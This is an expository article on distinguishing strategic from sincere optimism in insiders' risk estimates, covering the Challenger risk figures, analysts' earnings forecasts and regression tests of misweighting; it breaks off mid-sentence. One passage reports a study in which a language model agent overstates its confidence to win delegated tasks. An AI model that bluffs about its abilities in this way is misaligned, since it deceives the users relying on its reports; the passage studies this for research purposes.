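# Telling strategic from biased optimism in insiders' private risk estimates

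## What strategic and biased optimism are

Strategic optimism and biased optimism are two ways in which an insider can come to report a rosier estimate than the evidence supports. A strategic optimist reports a better estimate than the one they believe in order to gain something, such as funding, a contract or a client's goodwill. A biased optimist reports what they believe, but the evidence doesn't justify the belief. Both can report the same figure. Much of the research on telling them apart comes from finance, where stock analysts make huge numbers of company earnings forecasts and the true figures come out soon afterwards. The same problem arises wherever the people who know most about a danger also have a stake in the answer, from rocket launches to AI developers' assessments of their own models.

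### One low estimate, three explanations

After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

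Perhaps the managers knew more. An insider here means someone who has evidence about a risk or an outcome that outsiders lack. Good inside evidence should move an estimate away from what the public would guess. NASA officials argued along these lines. About 1 in 25 earlier rocket flights had failed, but those rockets carried no crew, and the officials held that crewed programmes had a different history and philosophy.

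Feynman didn't accept this and offered two other explanations. Management may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep the funding coming. Or the managers may have sincerely believed their figure, which would show an astonishing lack of communication with their own engineers.

Hindsight has nearly ruled out the idea that management had better information. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports a retrospective analysis from 2011 that put the risk of losing the crew on the first Shuttle flight at about 1 in 12, so the engineers were probably too optimistic as well. The managers' error doesn't settle whether they believed what they said. Feynman had documents, testimony and interviews, and he still left the motive open.

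### Signals and weights

A useful baseline is what an honest and competent insider would report. *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information* (Chen and Jiang, 2005) sets out this baseline for analysts who forecast a company's earnings. Each analyst has two pieces of evidence. One is the consensus, the estimate that public information supports, which researchers usually measure by averaging existing forecasts. The other is a private signal, the analyst's own evidence about those earnings, which outsiders don't see. Each equals the true value plus a random error, and the two errors are independent.

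The right way to combine them depends on how noisy each one is. Call the precision of the signal $p_y$ and that of the consensus $p_c$, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. The weight on the private signal that minimises the expected squared error of the forecast is then

$$h = \frac{p_y}{p_y + p_c}.$$

This is the efficient weight. The actual weight, $k$, is the weight the reported forecast gives to the signal. If $y$ is the signal and $c$ is the consensus, the reported forecast is $f = ky + (1-k)c$.

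Suppose the consensus is that a company will earn $1.00 a share. One analyst's research gives a private signal of $1.40. The consensus is three times as precise as this signal, so $h$ is 0.25 and the best forecast is 0.25 × 1.40 + 0.75 × 1.00 = $1.10. An analyst who gives the signal a weight of 0.5 reports $1.20 instead.

That is overweighting, which means that $k$ is greater than $h$, whatever the reason. Chen and Jiang measure its degree by the ratio of the two weights, which here is 2. That is enough to waste the signal completely, because the expected squared error at a weight of 0.5 is a third higher than at 0.25, the same as if the analyst had ignored the digging and repeated the consensus.

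An investor who sees only the $1.20 and the $1.00 faces the same problem as in the Shuttle case, because three different kinds of analyst could have reported $1.20. An analyst with much better sources, whose efficient weight really was 0.5, would have been right to report it. An analyst whose efficient weight is 0.25, but who sincerely believes it is 0.5, would report the same figure. So would one who knows that the best estimate is $1.10 but adds ten cents because a bold forecast brings in trading commissions.

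Researchers study strategic and biased optimism by comparing forecasters with one another and comparing forecasts made at different times. These comparisons require a few more terms. A forecaster's ability is the precision of their private signals relative to the consensus, measured by $h$ in this model. Their track record is the accuracy they have shown up to a given date, which both they and everyone else can see. Track record often differs from ability, since a mediocre analyst can have a lucky year. The outcome date is the day the true value becomes public, such as the day a company releases its earnings.

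Many risks have no such day. The Challenger flight was the Shuttle's 25th, and a vehicle with a 1 in 100 chance of failing on each flight would get through the first 24 without a loss almost four times in five. The clean record therefore did little to show whether the engineers' figure or management's was more accurate. The publication of an assessment doesn't count as an outcome date either. When an AI developer publishes a risk report, meaning its written assessment of the catastrophic risk from its models, outsiders learn the developer's judgement but not whether it was correct.

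### Overweighting, optimistic weighting and added bias

People often confuse three different ways of getting a forecast wrong. In the example, the analyst overweights the private signal whether the news is good or bad. Under optimistic weighting, the analyst gives too much weight to favourable private signals and too little to unfavourable ones. With added bias, the analyst weighs everything correctly and then adds the same favourable amount to every forecast.

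The table shows what each type of forecaster reports after good, neutral and bad private news, with the consensus fixed at $1.00 and the efficient weight at 0.25. The weights and the five cents are arbitrary.

| Forecaster | Signal 1.40 | Signal 1.00 | Signal 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient (weight 0.25) | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Overweighting (weight 0.5 throughout) | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Optimistic weighting (0.5 on good news, 0.1 on bad) | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
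| Added bias (weight 0.25, plus 0.05) | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

If the three kinds of news are equally common, the overweighting forecaster is right on average and merely erratic. The other two are both about five cents too high on average, so someone who looked only at average error could not tell them apart. What separates them is the shape of the whole set of forecasts. As Chen and Jiang point out, added bias slides every forecast up by the same distance, while optimistic weighting stretches the forecasts above the consensus and squeezes those below it towards the consensus. (They find the lopsided pattern in real analysts' forecasts, over and above a constant bias.)

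Lower risk is better, so optimism lowers a risk estimate instead of raising it. An insider who weights evidence optimistically gives a lot of weight to a reassuring test result and finds reasons to discount a worrying one.

None of these patterns is enough to identify a motive. An analyst might discount bad news about a company to please its management, or because they chose to follow the company out of a sincere belief in its prospects.

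### Overconfidence and optimism

Researchers use "overconfidence" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech, where it means roughly the same as optimism. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy divide it into overestimation (thinking you did better than you did), overplacement (thinking you are better than other people when you aren't) and overprecision (being too sure that what you believe is accurate). People show overprecision when psychologists ask them for ranges that should contain the right answer 90% of the time, and the ranges contain it less than half the time. Overprecision need not be optimistic, since a student can be far too sure of having failed.

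In the forecasting literature, overconfidence means something close to overprecision about one's own evidence. *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) describes overconfident forecasters as those who underestimate the noise in their private information. Here, too, overconfidence means sincerely believing one's own information to be more precise than it is. This may be a narrower trait than the one psychologists call overconfidence, since *Overweighting Private Information* (Fellner and Krügel, 2010) measured both and found that overweighting a private signal was unrelated to poor calibration.

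Overconfidence differs from optimism when the news is bad. If the overconfident analyst in the example receives a private signal of $0.60, the best forecast is $0.90, but the analyst reports $0.80, which is too gloomy. Over many forecasts, an overconfident person's errors in the two directions tend to cancel, whereas the errors of someone who always leans towards the favourable answer accumulate. But no one can tell the two apart from a single report based on good news. An overconfident insider who has seen reassuring evidence shows biased optimism, because they sincerely believe a better number than that evidence supports.

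### Why motive matters for the remedy

It matters whether an insider's low risk estimates are strategic or biased, because the available remedies work on different faults. Marking the estimates up without knowing the motive may therefore not be enough.

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) examines this problem in projects such as railways, tunnels and opera houses, which regularly cost more than their promoters forecast. It calls sincere over-optimism delusion and strategic over-optimism deception. To discourage deception, it recommends that forecasters bear the consequences of their errors. Local authorities should put their own money into a scheme, private lenders should provide at least a third of the capital without a government guarantee, and the most egregious forecasts might warrant criminal penalties. To reduce delusion,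 it recommends the outside view, which means setting aside the project's details and looking at how similar projects turned out. More generally, sincere forecasters improve when they meet similar problems often and learn the results quickly.

Penalties and rewards reduce biased optimism much less than strategic optimism, because a person who is sincerely mistaken doesn't know there is anything to correct. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi a set of reasoning problems that people reliably get wrong, and offered some of them a bonus worth more than a month's income, 100 times the standard payment. Those students spent about 40% longer on the problems, but their answers barely improved. On five of the six tasks the error rate was statistically indistinguishable from the rate at standard pay, and even at the highest stakes between 40% and 90% of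 answers were wrong. The problems tested base rates, anchoring and logic rather than optimism about one's own project, so the result applies to risk estimates only by analogy, but it counts against the hope that people will judge accurately once enough depends on it.

Feedback and calibration training don't correct strategic reporters, because they already know their estimates are too optimistic. An interviewee in a British study that Flyvbjerg and colleagues draw on said that planners often know the real costs, and know that the budget is too low, but find it hard to tell the politicians because high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

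Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest using the circumstances to judge whether an optimistic estimate reflects delusion or deception. Weather forecasters get fast feedback and gain nothing by lying, so neither is likely. Founders who own most of their company have little reason to mislead themselves on purpose, yet a third of them regard success as certain when more than 80% of such ventures fail, which looks like delusion. Computer-games companies release titles often enough to know how long the work takes and still announce dates they miss, which looks like deception. This is a sensible way to form a first guess, but it can't settle a particular case, and an incentive to mislead often coincides with limited feedback. Rail projects, for example, overrun their budgets by about twice as much as roads. Their promoters compete for discretionary grants, which gives them a reason to understate costs,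 but rail projects are also rarer, so there is less to learn from. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that delusion and deception are often hard to tell apart.

In that situation they use a correction that does not require a diagnosis. The British Department for Transport requires promoters to add an uplift to their cost estimates, computed from the overruns of comparable finished projects. For a road, the uplift is 15% if the funder will accept an even chance of an overrun, and 32% if it will accept only a one-in-five chance. This works well for sincere bias as long as the size of the bias does not change. But a strategic promoter who expects the 15% uplift can submit a lower estimate to begin with. The Department's advice pairs the uplift with a rule that makes the local authority pay at least half of any later cost increase. The method also requires a set of finished projects with known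 outcomes to compute the uplift from.

All this assumes that an insider either believes the favourable estimate or doesn't. Motivated belief is an awkward case in between, a sincere belief partly shaped by an incentive to hold it. According to Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, people trade off accuracy against desirability mostly without noticing, and the resulting beliefs resist evidence as an honest mistake might, yet shift with what people stand to gain or lose by holding them, much as a deliberate misstatement would.

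## Why incentives and overconfidence leave the same mark on forecasts

Outsiders can't see a forecaster's private signal, so they can't directly check how much weight the forecaster gave it. But if they eventually learn the true value, they can find out whether the weight was too large. A forecaster who relies too heavily on private evidence moves too far from the consensus, so the true value is, on average, closer to the consensus than the forecast is. Outsiders can learn much less from this pattern about whether the forecaster overweighted the signal on purpose.

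### Detecting misweighting without the signal

Chen and Jiang use a regression. A forecast that gives the private signal $y$ a weight of $k$ differs from the consensus $c$ by

$$f - c = k(y - c).$$

The best estimate of the true value $z$, given both pieces of evidence, is $c + h(y-c)$, where $h$ is the efficient weight. Subtracting this from the forecast gives the error to expect:

$$E[f - z \mid y, c] = (k-h)(y-c) = \left(1 - \frac{h}{k}\right)(f - c).$$

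The last expression does not contain the signal. After the outcome date, a researcher knows the forecast, the consensus and the true value. With enough forecasts, the researcher can regress the errors on the deviations from the consensus, and the slope estimates $1 - h/k$. The slope is zero if the forecaster weights the evidence efficiently, positive if they overweight their private signal and negative if they underweight it.

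The overweighting analyst in the earlier example reported $1.20, which is 20 cents above the consensus and 10 cents above the best estimate. The expected error is therefore half the deviation from the consensus, which matches the formula's result of 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

The slope should be zero for an efficient forecaster because they know how far their forecast is from the consensus before they publish. If that distance predicted their error, they could have used it to improve the forecast.

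The slope depends only on the ratio of the two weights. A slope of 0.5 means the actual weight is double the efficient one, but a researcher can't tell whether the analyst used a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.25 or 0.1 instead of 0.05. The scale is also asymmetric, because using half the efficient weight gives a slope of −1 rather than −0.5.

Adding the same favourable amount to every forecast changes the intercept of the regression but not the slope. Optimistic weighting produces different slopes above and below the consensus. An analyst who gives good news a weight of 0.5 and bad news a weight of 0.1 would have a slope of 0.5 above the consensus and −1.5 below it. Chen and Jiang therefore run the regression separately for each side.

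Their second test only requires counting how often forecasts overshoot. A forecast overshoots if it is above both the consensus and the truth, or below both. An efficient forecast is in the middle of the values that the forecaster's evidence supports, so the truth is equally likely to fall on either side and the forecast overshoots half the time. An overweighting forecaster overshoots more often, and if the errors follow a normal distribution, the analyst with the doubled weight does so two-thirds of the time.

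This sign test is less sensitive to extreme results, because a forecast that misses by five dollars counts the same as one that misses by five cents. Mistakes in measuring the consensus also matter less, since they affect the count only when they put the forecast on the wrong side.

The sign test, however, assumes that the truth is equally likely to fall above or below an efficient forecast, which isn't so for rare disasters. Suppose an engineer correctly puts the chance of losing a rocket at 1 in 100 when the consensus is 1 in 25. On 99 flights out of 100 the rocket survives, so the outcome is below the engineer's estimate and the sign test counts an undershoot. The engineer would seem to underweight their private evidence badly, even though their estimate is exactly right. The regression doesn't have this bias, but it needs enough flights for some to fail.

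Able forecasters should depart further from the consensus, so the simpler approach of measuring how boldly forecasters depart from it, which some earlier studies took, can be misleading. If the consensus typically misses by 10 cents, an honest analyst with an efficient weight of 0.5 will typically be about 7 cents away from it. A weak analyst who should use a weight of 0.04 but doubles it to 0.08 will be only about 4 cents away, and so will look more timid than the honest analyst despite exaggerating.

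### What can go wrong with the tests

Both tests need a realised outcome, a consensus that the researcher can measure and a large number of forecasts.

The consensus should include only forecasts the analyst could have seen. Chen and Jiang average the forecasts issued at least a day earlier, giving more weight to recent ones. Including later forecasts would add news the analyst didn't have and move the average closer to the truth. An honest analyst's distance from that average would then partly measure the analyst's own error, and the regression would show overweighting where there was none.

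Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) explain in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* that averaging forecasts also counts public information too many times. Suppose public information points to $1.00, and ten analysts have independent signals that average $1.40, each a third as precise as the public information. Each analyst honestly gives their own signal a weight of 0.25, so the average forecast is $1.10. Someone who could see all ten signals would forecast about $1.31. A researcher who tested the average forecast as if it came from one person would find that it underweights private information, even though no analyst underweighted their own signal.

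The number of forecasts can also be misleading, because a surprise that affects a whole industry makes many analysts wrong in the same direction. Chen and Jiang have almost 1.4 million forecasts, but they group them by industry and quarter when calculating margins of error, which leaves an effective sample of around 4,500.

Random noise in the forecasts themselves is harder to deal with. An analyst might work from an outdated spreadsheet, round a figure carelessly or have a hunch that has nothing to do with the company. The forecast appears on both sides of the regression, once in the error $f-z$ and once in the deviation $f-c$, so anything that randomly pushes it up raises both. If an otherwise efficient forecast contains noise with standard deviation $s$, and without the noise its distance from the consensus would have standard deviation $d$, the slope is

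$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + d^2}.$$

In the running example, where the consensus typically misses by 10 cents, $d$ is 5 cents. Noise of another 5 cents gives a slope of 0.5, the same slope as for the analyst who doubled the weight on the signal. The sign test doesn't solve the problem, because the noisy analyst overshoots about 62% of the time. A positive slope can therefore come from an analyst who has no incentive to exaggerate and doesn't overrate their evidence.

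Pooling different analysts can have a similar effect. If some add 2 cents to every forecast and others add 10, the differences between them act like noise and raise the slope, unless the researcher allows a separate intercept for each group.

### Strategic reasons to misweight

Forecasters who want to look good do not always exaggerate. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) first model a forecaster who wants a reputation for good information but doesn't yet know how good their information is. The audience infers the forecaster's private signal from the forecast and later learns the truth. The closer the signal was to the truth, the better the forecaster looks.

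Suppose the audience expects honesty. If an analyst with a signal of $1.40 honestly reports $1.10, the audience correctly infers the signal. But the analyst expects earnings of about $1.10, so a signal of $1.40 will probably look inaccurate. The analyst would rather the audience infer a signal of $1.10, and so reports what an honest analyst with that signal would report, which is 0.25 × 1.10 + 0.75 × 1.00, or about $1.03. The weight on the real signal falls from $h$ to $h^2$, here from 0.25 to 0.0625, and the regression slope is −3.

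The trick works only on an audience that doesn't expect it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that once the audience understands the incentive, no equilibrium exists in which the forecaster reveals the whole signal. In one equilibrium, the forecaster conveys only whether the news is good or bad. With the numbers above, the audience would treat the two messages as forecasts of about $1.04 and $0.96. These are correct on average, so the slope is zero, but they leave out most of what the forecaster knows. An outsider would be wrong to take the zero slope as a sign of honesty.

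The result depends on how the audience judges forecasters. If the audience committed to scoring them only by the size of their errors, forecasters would do best by forecasting honestly.

Contests push forecasters in the opposite direction. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, runs a survey of economic forecasters and usually writes about the most accurate one. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, a large number of forecasters compete for a prize, and those who turn out to be exactly right share it. The honest forecast has the best chance of being right. But the chance is nearly flat around its peak, so moving a little further from the consensus costs almost nothing, and fewer rivals will be there to share the prize. When everyone reasons this way, each forecaster uses the weight

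$$k = \frac{\sqrt{p_y^2 + 4p_yp_c} - p_y}{2p_c},$$

where $p_y$ and $p_c$ are the precisions of the signal and the consensus. This is always greater than the efficient weight. For the analyst whose efficient weight is 0.25 it comes to about 0.43, which turns a forecast of $1.10 into one of about $1.17 and gives a slope of 0.42. Forecasters with very little information exaggerate the most in proportion. Someone whose efficient weight is 0.01 would use almost ten times that.

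Reputation can also encourage exaggeration if forecasters know how good they are. Better-informed people's honest estimates vary more, so a bold forecast suggests a well-informed forecaster. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, study this in managers who make a series of investment decisions. To seem like fast learners, the managers first exaggerate their own information, but later they become too conservative and are unwilling to change their investments in response to new information. The truth is never revealed in their model. In models where it is, the incentive to look bold competes with the incentive to shade forecasts towards the consensus. According to Marinovic and colleagues, forecasters tend to be bold when public information is already precise, and cautious when the truth is very uncertain.

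A concern for reputation can therefore produce a positive slope, a negative slope or no slope at all. Marinovic and colleagues combine the reputational motive with the contest and find one exact balance at which the competing incentives cancel out and every forecaster reports honestly. That balance would be a coincidence in practice, but because it is possible, we can't infer from accurate weighting that a forecaster has nothing to gain from misreporting.

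In all these models the forecaster doesn't care whether the news is good or bad, but many insiders do. Stock analysts may want investment-banking business for their employer or access to a company's managers, and either gives them a reason to issue favorable forecasts. Chen and Jiang quote a research official at the bank CSFB who said in 2001, "I will NOT lower numbers on AOL, even though they can't make them." The official's reason was that a company stops talking to analysts who irritate it.

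The pattern that incentives leave in forecasts depends on how the reward works. A fixed reward for favourable forecasts adds a constant and changes only the intercept. In the model in *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts* (Blanes i Vidal, 2003), the distortion grows as the news gets better. Investors don't know whether the analyst is honest or biased, and they find very optimistic forecasts the least believable. A biased analyst with good news therefore has to exaggerate more to get the same response, which gives investors more reason to discount optimistic forecasts. Beyond a certain point, raising the forecast has no effect on them. This produces a positive slope above the consensus that weakens as the news gets worse. In the paper's data, earnings averaged only 2 cents above the consensus when forecasts were 10 cents above it, and 13 cents below when forecasts were 10 cents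 below.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models statements of confidence instead of forecasts of an outside quantity. An AI agent knows whether its chance of completing a task is high or low, and reports one or the other to a user. The agent earns a fee whenever the user hands over the task, even if the agent then fails. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest and sees its performance only on the tasks handed over.

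Honest reporting isn't an equilibrium here either. If the user believed every report, they would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, so a dishonest agent could bluff without losing trust. How much the agent bluffs depends on its reputation. If the user would still trust the agent after a failure, the agent claims high confidence on every hard task. If it would lose the next fee after one failure, it bluffs every time only when the ratio of the current fee's value to the next one's exceeds the chance of failing. Otherwise it bluffs on some hard tasks and admits low confidence on the rest.

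The agent can also understate its confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks, so this can happen only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority. Even then, an agent that understates its confidence on easy tasks also overstates it on some hard ones. So knowing that an insider is strategic is not quite enough to know which way to correct the report, although overstatement is the more natural guess in this model.

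### Sincere reasons to misweight

People can sincerely overweight a signal because they are overconfident. In *Learning to be Overconfident*, Gervais and Odean (2001) explain how overconfidence could arise from experience. A trader in their model starts out not knowing their own ability and infers it from successes and failures, but takes too much credit for the successes. On average, the trader's overconfidence grows early in their career, then declines as they get a better idea of their real ability.

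Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) found evidence that people can also become overconfident by judging their ability from the investments they have sold. Investors at a Dutch bank who more often sold for a gain were overconfident in their investment ability, and the same pattern appeared in experiments. Selling winners gives a person a record of successes, regardless of how their remaining investments have done. In the experiments, this biased learning also led people to take more risk.

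Forecasters can also be underconfident and give their signals too little weight. This produces a negative slope, as does shading forecasts towards the consensus to protect a reputation.

Forecasters may also honestly disagree about what public information means. One economist's model may always predict slightly higher growth than other models do. If the difference carries no real information, it acts like the random noise described above and raises the slope. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that such differences could inflate their estimate of exaggeration. Such a forecaster needn't be overconfident about their private evidence, although one could say that they trust their model too much.

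Sincere forecasters can also treat good and bad news differently. Chen and Jiang suggest that an analyst who chose to follow a company because they liked it might justify the choice by overrating the precision of good news and underrating that of bad news. The slopes would then be positive above the consensus and negative below it, as they would be for an analyst trying to please the company's management.

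### Identical forecasts from different motives

For most strategic forecasters, there is a sincere one who would report the same thing every time. The contest entrant with an efficient weight of 0.25 uses a weight of 0.43. A sincere analyst who believes their signal is 2.3 times as precise as it really is would also use 0.43. Given the same signals and consensus, the two would publish identical forecasts, so no amount of data on forecasts, the consensus and outcomes could distinguish them.

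The same construction works for any weight between zero and one. If a strategic forecaster uses weight $k$, a sincere forecaster who believes their signal has precision $p_c k/(1-k)$ will use the same weight. The construction fails only when the weight exceeds one, as it would if an analyst with a signal of $1.40 reported $1.50, because trust in a signal, however strong, can't by itself move a forecast past that signal. A weight above one would therefore be useful for catching extreme exaggeration, but a researcher who can't see the signal would need a separate estimate of $h$ to detect it.

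The table groups the explanations by the pattern they leave in the regression.

| Pattern | Strategic explanations | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Positive slope for good and bad news | Competing in a contest; showing off known ability; attracting trades with bold forecasts | Overconfidence; uninformative differences between forecasters' models; random noise |
| Negative slope for good and bad news | Shading towards the consensus for an audience that expects honesty | Underconfidence |
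| Zero slope, zero intercept | Reporting only whether news is good or bad; opposing incentives that cancel | Efficient weighting |
| Zero slope, favourable intercept | A fixed reward for favourable forecasts | The same sincere optimism about every case |
| Positive slope above the consensus, negative below | Pleasing the company's management | Overrating the precision of good news and underrating that of bad news |

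A positive slope rules out underconfidence and the strategic theory that forecasters mainly shade towards the consensus. But whatever the slope, at least one strategic explanation and one bias explanation remain. Marinovic and colleagues found overweighting when they fitted their model to forecasts of US economic growth. They attributed it to competition between forecasters, but they concede that overconfidence would also fit.

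An outsider may not always need to know a forecaster's motive to correct the forecast. If the weight the forecaster puts on the private signal and the efficient weight are known and constant, anyone can work back from the forecast to the signal and calculate the best estimate. This works for both a contest entrant and an overconfident analyst while the contest lasts. When it ends, the same correction will fail for the entrant, who will go back to reporting honestly, but it will still work for the analyst, who will remain overconfident.

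### Separating incentives from beliefs

To tell strategic from biased optimism, a researcher needs something that changes the forecaster's incentives but not their beliefs, or their beliefs but not their incentives. If the reported forecasts change when only the incentives change, at least part of the distortion is strategic.

Researchers can try to separate incentives from overconfidence by comparing the forecasts people make under their own names with those they make anonymously, or by studying an outside event that changes forecasters' rewards. Marinovic and colleagues cite Hong and Kacperczyk's 2010 study of mergers between brokerage houses, which reduced competition among analysts. Hong and Kacperczyk found that bias tends to be lower when competition is greater. A merger gives an analyst at another firm no obvious reason to change their mind about the companies they follow, so a change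 in bias after a merger is better evidence about incentives than a simple comparison of biased and unbiased analysts.

Arghal and colleagues could change the incentives directly because their forecaster was a language model. In one experiment they gave the model its true chance of success on each task, so it did not have to estimate that chance itself. It still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks where the chance was low. In another experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and had to estimate its own chances. When they simply asked for its confidence, the average was 82% and its accuracy was 73%, a gap of nearly 10 percentage points. Inside the game, where it gained from being trusted, the gap was about 19 points.

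Someone who saw only the reports from the game would have concluded that the model was overconfident, without knowing that half of the excess confidence was there before the game began. Even someone with both figures couldn't be sure that the earlier half was sincere error, because training on human approval may already have rewarded the model for sounding sure of itself.

*Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes a way to detect misreporting with only one extra choice. A person states a probability under a payment rule that rewards accuracy, but may also care about what others do with the answer. The researcher then offers a choice between two lotteries. People who reported a higher probability than they believe prefer one lottery, and people who reported a lower one prefer the other. Sincere people are indifferent, however overconfident they are, because the method tests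 whether the report matches the person's belief, not whether the belief is accurate. The method can therefore distinguish misreporting from overconfidence, but it needs a forecaster who agrees to take part, and the payments depend on an outcome that everyone can eventually see.

It is hard to change forecasters' beliefs without also changing their incentives. Past success, for example, may change both. Gervais and Odean's theory predicts that success makes people overconfident. Chen and Jiang point out that investors trade more on the forecasts of analysts with good track records, so a strategic analyst has more to gain from exaggerating after a public success. Overconfidence and strategic exaggeration therefore both predict more overweighting after a good run. Feedback that only the forecaster saw would be a cleaner test.

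Incentives can also affect beliefs through hiring, as well as through the motivated reasoning that Bénabou and Tirole describe. *Confidence and Organizations* (2026) models an organisation that chooses an employee partly for how that person interprets private information, and finds that such selection can act as an indirect source of incentives. If brokerages that profit from bold forecasts hired overconfident analysts, a researcher comparing brokerages would find more exaggeration where it pays better, even if all the analysts believed their own forecasts.

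Following the same people through a change in their incentives avoids the selection problem. It doesn't fully rule out motivated belief, because people may gradually come to believe whatever the new incentives favour. Getting two estimates from the same person at the same time, one that affects their rewards and one that doesn't, reduces this risk the most.

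## Tests by ability and by timing in company earnings forecasts

Stock analysts rarely give researchers a second, private estimate to compare with the published one. Chen and Jiang therefore tried to infer analysts' motives from which analysts misweight evidence and when. They collected 1,367,599 quarterly earnings forecasts by 5,306 analysts, covering 3,195 companies between 1985 and March 2001. They concluded that incentives explain more of the misweighting than psychological bias does, but sincere forecasters could produce more of these patterns than Chen and Jiang acknowledge.

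### Good news and bad news

The table shows their main results. The slope relates forecast errors to deviations from the consensus and estimates $1 - h/k$. The third column gives the ratio of the actual weight to the efficient weight implied by the slope.

| Forecasts | Slope | Implied $k/h$ | Overshoot rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.19 | 1.2 | 50.6% |
| Above the consensus | 0.75 | 4.0 | 67.4% |
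| Below the consensus | −0.14 | 0.88 | 41.2% |

Chen and Jiang describe the slope of 0.75 as overweighting by 75%, which greatly understates the overweighting. A slope of 0.75 means $h/k$ is 0.25, so analysts with good news gave their private evidence four times the weight it deserved. Analysts with bad news gave their private evidence about 12% too little weight.

The overall slope is much less secure than the difference between good and bad news. When Chen and Jiang divide the errors and deviations by the company's share price, the overall slope changes from 0.19 to −0.17, which would mean that analysts underweight their private evidence on average. They suggest that analysts who cover high-priced shares overweight more. Even so, the claim that analysts overweight in general looks weak, given that the overshoot rate is also almost exactly half. The scaled figures show a stronger asymmetry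 between good and bad news, with slopes of 0.95 above the consensus and −0.59 below it.

Chen and Jiang call this asymmetry optimistic weighting, but general optimism that varies in size could also produce it. Suppose that long before a company reports, forecasts are typically 20 cents above or below the consensus, and both groups are 20 cents too high on average. Shortly before the report, they are 5 cents above or below the consensus, and both groups are 5 cents too high on average. At neither date does an analyst's deviation predict the error, so there is no misweighting. But a researcher who pools the two dates will find that bigger deviations in either direction go with bigger errors, and will get a slope of 1 above the consensus and −1 below it.

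The paper rules out a constant added bias as the whole explanation, because a constant can't create a slope and the intercepts are nearly the same for good and bad news, at about 13 cents. It doesn't rule out a bias that grows when earnings are harder to predict. Chen and Jiang also argue that favourable forecasts are more spread out than unfavourable ones, as optimistic weighting implies, but their summary statistics don't obviously fit this. The lowest 1% of forecasts were at least 47 cents below the consensus, while the highest 1% were at least 33 cents above it.

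The same doubt applies to the overshoot rates. A forecast below the consensus overshoots only if it is also below actual earnings. The 41.2% overshoot rate for unfavourable forecasts therefore means that up to 58.8% of them were too high, compared with 67.4% of favourable forecasts. Most of the gap between the two overshoot rates comes from forecasts being too high whether the news was good or bad.

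### Measuring ability

Chen and Jiang's test of motive starts from Gervais and Odean's theory, in which people don't know their own ability and take too much credit for success. If that is why analysts overweight, they reason, overweighting should depend on an analyst's track record but not on true ability once the record is held fixed. Strategic analysts, however, know their own ability. The able ones can expect long careers and have more to lose from a large error, so they should exaggerate less. Both theories predict more overweighting after a good record, so the test distinguishes them by the effect of ability.

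The test needs a measure of ability that exaggeration can't affect. Exaggerating makes even an able analyst less accurate, so Chen and Jiang instead count how often an analyst's forecast falls on the same side of the consensus as the company's actual earnings. If the consensus is $1.00 and the company earns $1.15, forecasts of $1.10 and $1.40 are both hits, and a forecast of $0.95 is a miss. The score is the share of hits minus the share of misses, so it runs from −1 to 1.

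The weight on the signal drops out because any positive weight puts the forecast on the same side of the consensus as the signal. The analyst in the running example is above $1.00 whether they report the efficient $1.10 or the exaggerated $1.20. If the errors in the signal and the consensus are normal, the expected score depends only on the efficient weight:

$$\text{Ability} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{h}.$$

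An analyst with an efficient weight of 0.25 moves the consensus in the right direction two-thirds of the time and scores about 0.33. The average score in the data is 0.247, which corresponds to being right about 62% of the time and to an efficient weight of roughly 0.14.

The implied weights give a rough check on the slopes. Four times the efficient weight of 0.14 is about 0.57, which an overconfident analyst could sincerely use. But the slope of 0.95 in the price-scaled data implies a weight twenty times the efficient one, or nearly 3, and even complete trust in a signal justifies a weight of only 1. Either analysts exaggerate wildly or, more plausibly, the slopes reflect something besides misweighting.

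Chen and Jiang measure the track record with the same score but include only forecasts whose outcomes were already public. The next table shows how much the slope changes when each variable rises by one unit.

| Variable | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Ability score | −1.452 | −1.172 |
| Track record | 0.805 | 0.474 |
| Daily trading in the share, $ billions | 0.726 | 0.104 (not significant) |
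| Employer underwrites for the company within two years | 1.65 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Time before the earnings release, hundreds of days | 0.354 | −0.150 |

Ability has a large effect on the slope. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the ability score lowers the slope by 0.79 for good news and 0.64 for bad news. Analysts with better track records have higher slopes. These effects have the signs that Chen and Jiang expected if analysts were acting strategically, and they conclude that less skilled analysts know they are less skilled and gamble by trying to stand out from other analysts.

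However, not all strategic theories predict those signs. *Under weighting of Private Information by Top Analysts* models two analysts rewarded for relative accuracy and shows that strong analysts can stay close to public opinion while weak ones stand out, the reverse of what it says researchers conventionally expect. A strategic theory could therefore also have explained a positive coefficient on ability.

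### Analysts who don't know how good they are

The signs in the table require neither strategy nor overconfidence. Chen and Jiang don't make this argument, but it follows from their equations.

Suppose two analysts have the same track record and know nothing else about their own ability. Both give their private signals a weight of 0.4. One of them is worse than the record suggests and has an efficient weight of 0.3, while the other is better and has an efficient weight of 0.5. Their slopes are

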